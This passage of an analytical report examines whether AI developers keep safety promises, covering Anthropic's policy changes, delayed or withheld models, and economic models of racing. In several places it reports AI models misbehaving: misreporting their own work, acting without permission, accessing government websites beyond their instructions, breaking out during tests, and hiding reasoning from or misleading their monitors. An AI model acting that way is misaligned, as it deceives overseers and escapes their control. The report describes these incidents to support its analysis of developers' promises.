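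By the autumn Anthropic was close to that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

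In a prospectus quoted by Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company also acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Meeting the threshold required a delay only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

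Anthropic did later pause, even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off training its next one. Amodei described the delay in training as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. However, rivals and regulators could not have predicted from Anthropic's policy when it would pause.

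In his essay that day, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if the company itself no longer believed it could build AI safely (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. It also assumes that it is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which its competitors would presumably dispute.

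In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that it had hoped its thresholds would persuade others to act. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would publish its evidence, and governments and competitors would respond. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require them. But Anthropic found that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the US federal government had made little progress on safety.

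The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty made it difficult to convince others that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

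With ASL-3, Anthropic had dealt with the uncertainty by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards, which were not too burdensome. The higher levels looked much harder to meet. The company cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, which describes the strongest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

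Another reason Anthropic gave was that the old policy rewarded denying that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it would trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause, so managers had a reason not to. This problem affects any if-then commitment when the company that made it also decides whether the condition has been met. Having an independent party decide would also have addressed the problem, and would have left the promise in place.

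Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it was about to become much harder. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. The timing is suspicious, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. In either case, this is the time inconsistency described earlier, which can occur without bad faith.

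### Breach or exit?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He accepts that its biggest change is the retreat from an implied promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he maintains that he always saw such commitments mainly as a route to regulation, that he wrote about escape clauses from early on, and that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal. The primer does suggest an escape clause, but one that would apply when a rival outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models. Anthropic changed its policy before it claimed that this had happened.

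Critics reply that Anthropic's employees had made the policy sound much stronger. One says that staff told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and encouraged him to hold Anthropic to it. Others say that people chose jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky questions how common this was and has asked for specific examples. It matters how many people did so, because anyone who joined a company because of its promise has already given the company what the promise was meant to obtain.

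Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. Using the exit clause would have tempted the company to understate the risk its own models added. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a signal to the world that something was badly wrong, and they doubt that an admission in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in the Roadmap's goals.

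Anthropic did not violate the policy's terms by revising it. The policy allowed amendments, the company published the new text and its reasons, and nothing in the record shows that it trained or released a model that version 2.2 prohibited while that version was in force. But Anthropic made the change under its general power to amend, which has no conditions about danger, rather than under the exception it had written for dangerous rivals, which would have tied the change to a particular threat. Employees had also told people that the policy was binding, which was more than the document could support. Those people have good reason to say that Anthropic broke its word to them.

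If the withdrawal was legitimate, other companies' promises look weaker. OpenAI also treats its framework as a living document, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Such a promise holds only while the company that made it still agrees with it. Outsiders should look at the procedure for changing it, especially how much notice the developer must give and whether anyone independent has to consent.

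If the change was a breach, the penalty to Anthropic was probably smaller because the specialists best placed to judge it disagreed, even though everyone could see the change. Some concluded that they could no longer rely on the company's word. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a later exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his grievances. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a model, and thezvi agrees that they were substantial. A developer can evidently repair some of the damage to its reputation through its conduct, so another company might conclude that it could drop a promise and recover in the same way.

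### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Some other developers also make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. The most direct method is an exit clause, which releases a developer from its commitment if a rival acts in a specified way. A developer can also judge a system by its *marginal risk* (the risk it adds to what already exists), which falls once a rival has released something similar.

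| Framework | Effect of other developers' conduct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, 2025 | The most serious risk level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
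| xAI, 2025 | One limit on deployment is a test score: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It may proceed partly because its systems add little to the danger from others |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's condition is looser because it does not specify how many developers must fall short or by how much. Meta's wording is not an exit clause but has a similar effect, because Meta's model no longer uniquely enables a harm once another available model can enable it too. A rival's release does not change xAI's numerical limit, but xAI can change that number. A model that refuses test questions may also still comply with a determined attacker.

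Such flexibility is sometimes sensible, but the clauses can set each other off.

Suppose a company with no safety framework publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A second company, with a clause like OpenAI's, relaxes its safeguards but keeps them better than the first company's. A third, with a similar model and a test like Meta's, concludes that its model no longer enables anything unique and releases it. A fourth, with a condition like Google DeepMind's, did not react to a single careless firm, but it stops applying its own safeguards now that three developers have weaker protection. A fifth, under a policy like Anthropic's, can no longer find that all its competitors have contained the risk, and it proceeds because its system adds little to the risk from the other four.

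Each company may have applied its rules honestly. If the first release creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and each of the other four adds 0.3 percentage points, the total is 2.2%. Each of the four could truthfully say that it added less than a third of the existing risk, but together they more than doubled it. The process would not reverse itself if the first company improved its safeguards, because copies of its model would remain in circulation and none of these clauses sets a date for restoring the old standard.

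A policy change can start the same process without any release. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Anthropic's decision to turn requirements into recommendations is already a reason to do less for any developer whose safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

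## When have developers held a system back, and what did it cost them?

Developers have withheld, delayed or limited AI systems several times since 2019, most often in 2026. Most of the delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the developer usually had another model to sell in the meantime. Only a few of the decisions clearly followed from the developer's earlier statements. The cases can be compared by whether there was an earlier promise, who decided, what rivals had on the market, what the developer gave up and what happened next.

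### Two early delays

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk. It published larger and larger versions over nine months. No AI company had a safety framework at the time, so OpenAI was not keeping an earlier promise. It also had no product built on GPT-2, so waiting cost it little revenue. The episode made staged release a familiar idea, but it is poor evidence of how a company behaves when a delay is expensive.

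OpenAI faced more competition in July 2025, when it postponed an open-weight model for the second time in about a month. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had already embraced open models. Silicon UK quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the team, gave a broader reason, saying OpenAI wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis". The delay was short, as OpenAI released the model in August, but outsiders could not tell how much of it was for safety and how much for quality.

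### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model more advanced than its best public one, but did not put it on general sale. The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* describes the accompanying Project Glasswing as an effort to secure critical software. Because a model that finds security flaws can help people exploit them as well as repair them, Anthropic gave access to a small group of cyber defence partners, who could start repairs before attackers had the same tool.

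*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post in which Dario Amodei said Anthropic first had models of Fable 5's class in February. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He made this estimate while defending Anthropic against a critic, but a four-month delay is long in this industry.

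Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restriction. The head start for defenders was temporary. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. How useful the delay was depends on how much important software the partners repaired in those six months.

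No promise appears to have required any of this. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in the month it first had these models. Its remaining commitments to delay concerned the pace of AI progress, but it restricted Mythos because of hacking. So Anthropic held back a valuable model for months by choice, and outsiders could not have relied on it to do so.

By late June the US government was also involved in decisions about access to the most advanced models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that it is "hard to build when there's a moving target". Government involvement makes a company's conduct harder to interpret. For example, the suspension of Fable 5 after its launch would count as restraint by Anthropic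 only if Anthropic chose it freely.

### GPT-6 Astra and the training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. A published promise influenced the decision more clearly here than in any other case, since the threshold already existed. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

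OpenAI might well have slowed down even without the written threshold in its framework, because of other events that summer. A source told Axios that the break-in at Hugging Face, a month before the delay, had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

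Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. On 1 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says that the updates addressed complaints about cost and about a model that refused too often. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had to persuade investors that it was growing while also convincing governments that it was careful.

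OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after making the delay public, but at first it limited the strongest hacking features to trusted testers. Limiting a set of features costs much less than withholding a whole model, because most customers never need those features. It also does nothing about the model's other dangers. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which is a problem whatever the customer is using it for.

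Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* names the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and says the information they accessed was public. OpenAI then paused training and promised to resume only with additional safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had recently resumed, after the company cut off the models' internet access.

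The pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, but it added a safeguard that outsiders can identify and that directly addresses what went wrong, which is reasonable evidence that it kept this promise. It continued to sell its existing models throughout, so the pause mainly delayed future revenue.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its cheaper sibling

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September because of problems its researchers had found in testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

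The second fault was a downside of the model's greater persistence. OpenAI's Saachi Jain called the opposite fault "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. A developer that rewards persistence can easily end up with a model that keeps going when it should stop and ask.

At its developer conference the next day, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, so the cancellation left a gap only at the top of its range. The existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* says that GPT-6.2 Sol kept the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Combined with the GPT-6.2 prices in InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), this means that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input (a token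 is a short piece of text), a fifth of the $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Compared with an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling that model delayed the next increase in capability by only two to seven weeks. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on the cancelled model. Bloomberg reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. InfoCity reported that it was OpenAI's first public release with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

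Researchers welcomed the cancellation with reservations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it "peculiar" to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with faulty brakes.

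The comparison with faulty brakes also shows why this case is weaker evidence than it first appears. A car with bad brakes endangers its buyer, so the carmaker has a commercial reason to fix it. A developer has the same reason to fix an agent that misreports its own work or uses its customers' accounts without permission, because few businesses want one. A promise matters most when a model is a good product for its buyers but dangerous for everyone else. Mythos fits that description better, because many customers would have wanted it in April.

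### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model develops its basic abilities. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the model's alignment with what people intend.

The six-week pause in pretraining uses up a good part of any lead Anthropic has. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are a few months apart and that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale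 research during the pause (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). But it is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved, and it may extend the pause if security has not improved enough by January.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The author still believes the company moved something, because its October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The post adds that Anthropic's products arrived on time, with new versions of Fable and Mythos released on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

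Investors did not obviously treat the delay as a loss. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If a reputation for caution helps a company attract investors, staff or customers, that benefit can offset some of the losses from a public delay.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

A developer can also refuse to let a customer use an existing model for a new purpose. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model without those limits and threatened to treat the company as a security risk if it kept refusing.

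When Anthropic held out, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Such a label can lose a company more than one contract, because other firms that supply the military may avoid its products too. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

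Anthropic's refusal limited what Claude would do, but its effect on the department's options depends on the terms that OpenAI obtained. The refusal still shows that Anthropic kept to a stated limit against a powerful customer when giving way would have been profitable.

### Did a promise cause any of this?

| Case | Earlier promise | Who decided | Rivals | Given up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
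| GPT-2, 2019 | None | OpenAI | Few similar models | Little revenue | Full release after nine months |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | A framework, but Altman cited no threshold | OpenAI | Several open models | Less than a month | Release in August |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | None that clearly applied | Anthropic | Several months behind, by Anthropic's account | Part of that lead | General release in June |
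| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | "Critical" threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic kept updating its models | About four weeks, and wide sale of hacking features | Release with limits in September |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A condition for resuming, made with the pause | OpenAI | Anthropic kept releasing models | Less than eight weeks of training | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No threshold cited | OpenAI | Anthropic's Fable and Opus models | An October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
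| Claude for the military, 2026 | Existing limits on use | Anthropic | OpenAI willing to supply | A large customer | OpenAI's deal within hours |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | General promise already withdrawn | Anthropic | A few months apart | At least six weeks | Training due in January |

The developer made the decision in every case, and it usually had several reasons to hold the system back. To know whether a promise caused a delay, an outsider would have to know what the company would have done without the promise. It might have waited anyway because the model was unreliable, an incident had alarmed its staff, or officials were watching. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, remarks that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

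Withholding a dangerous model is stronger evidence that a developer is bound by its promise when the developer had more reason to release the model. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer is bound or that it decides case by case, and that a bound developer would withhold a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the model is also a bad product, a developer that decides case by case might withhold it 60% of the time. Seeing it withheld then raises the observer's confidence that the developer is bound from 50% to only 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If the model is an excellent product and a rival is about to launch, a developer that decides case by case might withhold it just 10% of the time. Seeing it withheld then raises the observer's confidence to 90%.

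The delay of GPT-6 Astra matches a written threshold, but it was short and followed an alarming incident, so it would raise a careful observer's confidence only moderately. The Mythos decision involved a larger sacrifice. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give something up, but hardly evidence about whether they would keep a promise. In the dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic kept to an existing limit even though it had a lot to lose and a rival was ready to take its place. This is probably the best evidence in the table that a developer can keep its word under pressure. But the dispute was with a customer who needed Anthropic's agreement, and a company can launch its own model without anyone else's agreement.

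The table also includes only delays that became public. It leaves out any launch that should have been stopped but went ahead, and any dangerous model that a company dropped without an announcement. It therefore cannot show how often developers keep such promises.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, or even impossible, to control in tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

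Some of the employees thought the companies should reserve their most advanced models for internal use. Others wanted to stop training new ones. Under a proposed compromise, outsiders would benefit from a model through finished products for science or business but have no direct access to it. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

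Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which employees used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. Anthropic did not plan to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains as a normal part of research. There is no reason to think that Anthropic withheld Model 2 because it was dangerous, but a promise about public release would not have limited this internal use, however dangerous the model had been.

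Internal use carries several of the risks people associate with release. A model can reach the outside world during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026, all during testing. Thieves can steal a model's weights from its developer, which is one reason Anthropic delayed its next training run. A model that writes code or generates training data for its successor could pass on an unnoticed flaw. Release adds the risk that customers will misuse the model, but it also lets outside researchers examine it and find problems its developer missed.

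Internal use also changes the developer's incentives. Suppose a model would earn its developer $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from internal use, mainly through faster research. Releasing the model would then add only $1.5 billion. If the developer's reputation is worth $4.5 billion, as in the earlier example, it will keep a promise not to release the model as long as outsiders have at least a one in three chance of recognising a breach. But it would break a promise not to use the model at all, even if outsiders were certain to recognise the breach, because the $6 billion is more than its reputation is worth. As models become more useful for AI research, promises about release may become easier to keep but protect people from less of the risk.

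Two members of Congress responded to the report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

Six days after the report, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it internally for research that would make later models more capable. Eadicicco describes this as part of an effort to prevent AI from building its successors without human intervention. The wait gives the company time to notice problems before the model influences the next one. Alignment and security work is exempt, but the blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research.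 The blog adds that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how employees used the model. Outsiders would notice if Anthropic launched a model early, but they would have almost no chance of noticing if an employee started using one on the tenth day.

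## Does competition make the promise harder to keep?

Competition usually makes the promise harder to keep, because having a rival increases what a developer gains by deploying. Economists who model this competition largely agree on that, but disagree about whether each additional rival makes the promise even harder to keep. When customers themselves suffer from an unsafe product, competition can make developers more careful.

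### What a rival adds to the gain

A developer keeps its promise only if the gain from breaking it, *G*, is no larger than the expected penalty. Without rivals, *G* is fairly small, because customers can't buy from anyone else, so waiting mainly delays the profit.

A developer that holds back a risky system may lose customers to a rival, and some will not come back. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and diverted resources from planned products to respond. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead can last. Users' requests and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster. And once an assistant has learned a customer's habits, switching to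 another becomes harder.

When deploying early could win a lasting lead, whether a developer keeps its promise can depend on how much that lead is worth. The developer in the earlier example would earn $2 billion by deploying and has a reputation worth $4.5 billion. Suppose that launching now also raises its chance of leading the market by five percentage points. If leadership is worth $20 billion, this adds $1 billion to *G*, and the developer still keeps its promise as long as outsiders have at least a two in three chance of recognising a breach. If leadership is worth $100 billion, it adds $5 billion, and the developer breaks its promise even if outsiders are certain to notice.

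A developer that falls behind may also lose investors and staff. Investors pay for the computing power for the next model, and researchers may prefer to work on the most advanced systems, especially if they own shares in the company. These losses are harder to estimate than lost sales, and they are not automatic. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

Competition can also raise or lower the penalty for breaking a promise. Rivals may force down the premium a trusted developer can charge, which makes its reputation worth less. But customers who care about a broken promise can punish the developer more easily when they have a good alternative.

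### More teams, and teams that know more

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Ability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can greatly improve its chances of winning by lowering *s* when μ is small.

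A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the two balance:

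*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. The gain from a small lead does not shrink in the same way.

The formulas for the other cases are longer, but they show the effect of knowledge as well as numbers. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of a disaster is as follows:

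| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival does so to stay ahead. In some cases, though, adding teams lowers the risk. If ability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is rarely weak.

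This is a problem for promises, because outsiders need information to check them. But a developer can show that it has kept its safeguards without revealing exactly how capable its next model is. The theoretical model also covers only a single race in which firms cannot negotiate. Knowledge of rivals may be more useful when firms are trying to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

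### Racing towards an outcome that firms expect to be bad

Taking more care slows Armstrong's teams down but uses none of their resources. In practice, safety work also takes researchers and computing power that a developer could have used to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. Firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

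According to the paper's abstract, dividing a fixed pool of resources, such as money and chips, among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the *conditional doom risk* (the chance of a catastrophe if someone reaches AGI) goes up.

A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows why. Suppose the industry spends $100 billion on speed and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. If one of two equal firms spends another $1 billion on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percentage points. One of ten equal firms would gain about 0.9 points, because it has more rivals to take share from. A firm's own safety work matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 10% with ten firms rather than 50% with two. Each of the ten firms therefore gains more from extra spending on speed, and less from safety work, than it would with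 a single rival.

The paper also finds that a firm expects to benefit from AGI being achieved only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

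Suppose that winning is worth $100 billion to a firm and that a catastrophe would cost it $200 billion, whoever caused it. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | Firm's chance of winning | Firm's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms race | 10% | 50% | +$25 billion |
| Five firms race | 20% | 20% | −$24 billion |
| The firm leaves and four others race | 18% | 0% | −$36 billion |

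With five firms in the race, each would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But a firm that leaves gives up its chance of winning and removes only a small part of the danger, so it stays. A promise to stop once the danger outweighs the benefits would therefore not be credible on its own, because a firm could sincerely believe that the race had become harmful and still do better by continuing. The Harris School of Public Policy points out that this may help explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions.

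In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the conditional doom risk also depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

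Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which bind a firm to a slower and safer course, can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down as well, and all the firms may end up better off. This gives a firm a commercial reason to want a credible promise, but it does not make the promise credible, because the result assumes that competitors already believe it. Firms likewise have a selfish motive to support rules that bind everyone, since such rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

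### Are two rivals worse than ten?

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful but also more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the risk to everyone depends only on the player with the loosest limits. If there is no catastrophe, players with more powerful technology are more likely to win a prize.

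A player with tighter limits than another player can loosen them to match without adding any risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All players therefore end up with the same limits, and the player that values winning most determines how strict those limits can be. A developer that promised to be stricter than its rivals would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. This conclusion is too strong for AI, because five dangerous systems are probably riskier than one, but it shows why a careful firm might find its own restraint pointless.

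Polborn finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger. Adding more makes them less reckless, because a slightly stronger technology is then less likely to change who wins. However, he notes that this depends on the prize being fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and the threshold can be calculated from his mathematics.

Let *N* be the number of players and π the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Let α measure how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. The pull towards looser limits is then

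α × π × (*N* − 1) / (*N* × (*N* + π)).

For limits to last, this must not exceed the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the limits are loosened by 1%. With α = 1, the pull is:

| Value of winning, compared with the loss from a catastrophe | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Equal | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
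| Ten times | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

If the prize is small, the pull is strongest with two players. If winning is worth ten times the loss, the pull is strongest with four players, and it is stronger with ten than with two. An AI company could plausibly be in the bottom row of the table, because it cannot lose more than it is worth but might expect an enormous prize. Throughout the table, the size of the prize matters more than the number of players. For two players, the pull is about 17 times as strong in the bottom row as in the top one.

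The two papers differ partly because safety uses up resources only in the later one. Gan uses another model, in which each developer also races harder as others join. It would therefore be unwise to assume a market with ten developers is much safer or much more dangerous than one with five. There is better support for a difference between having no rival and having one.

### When everyone shares the ruin

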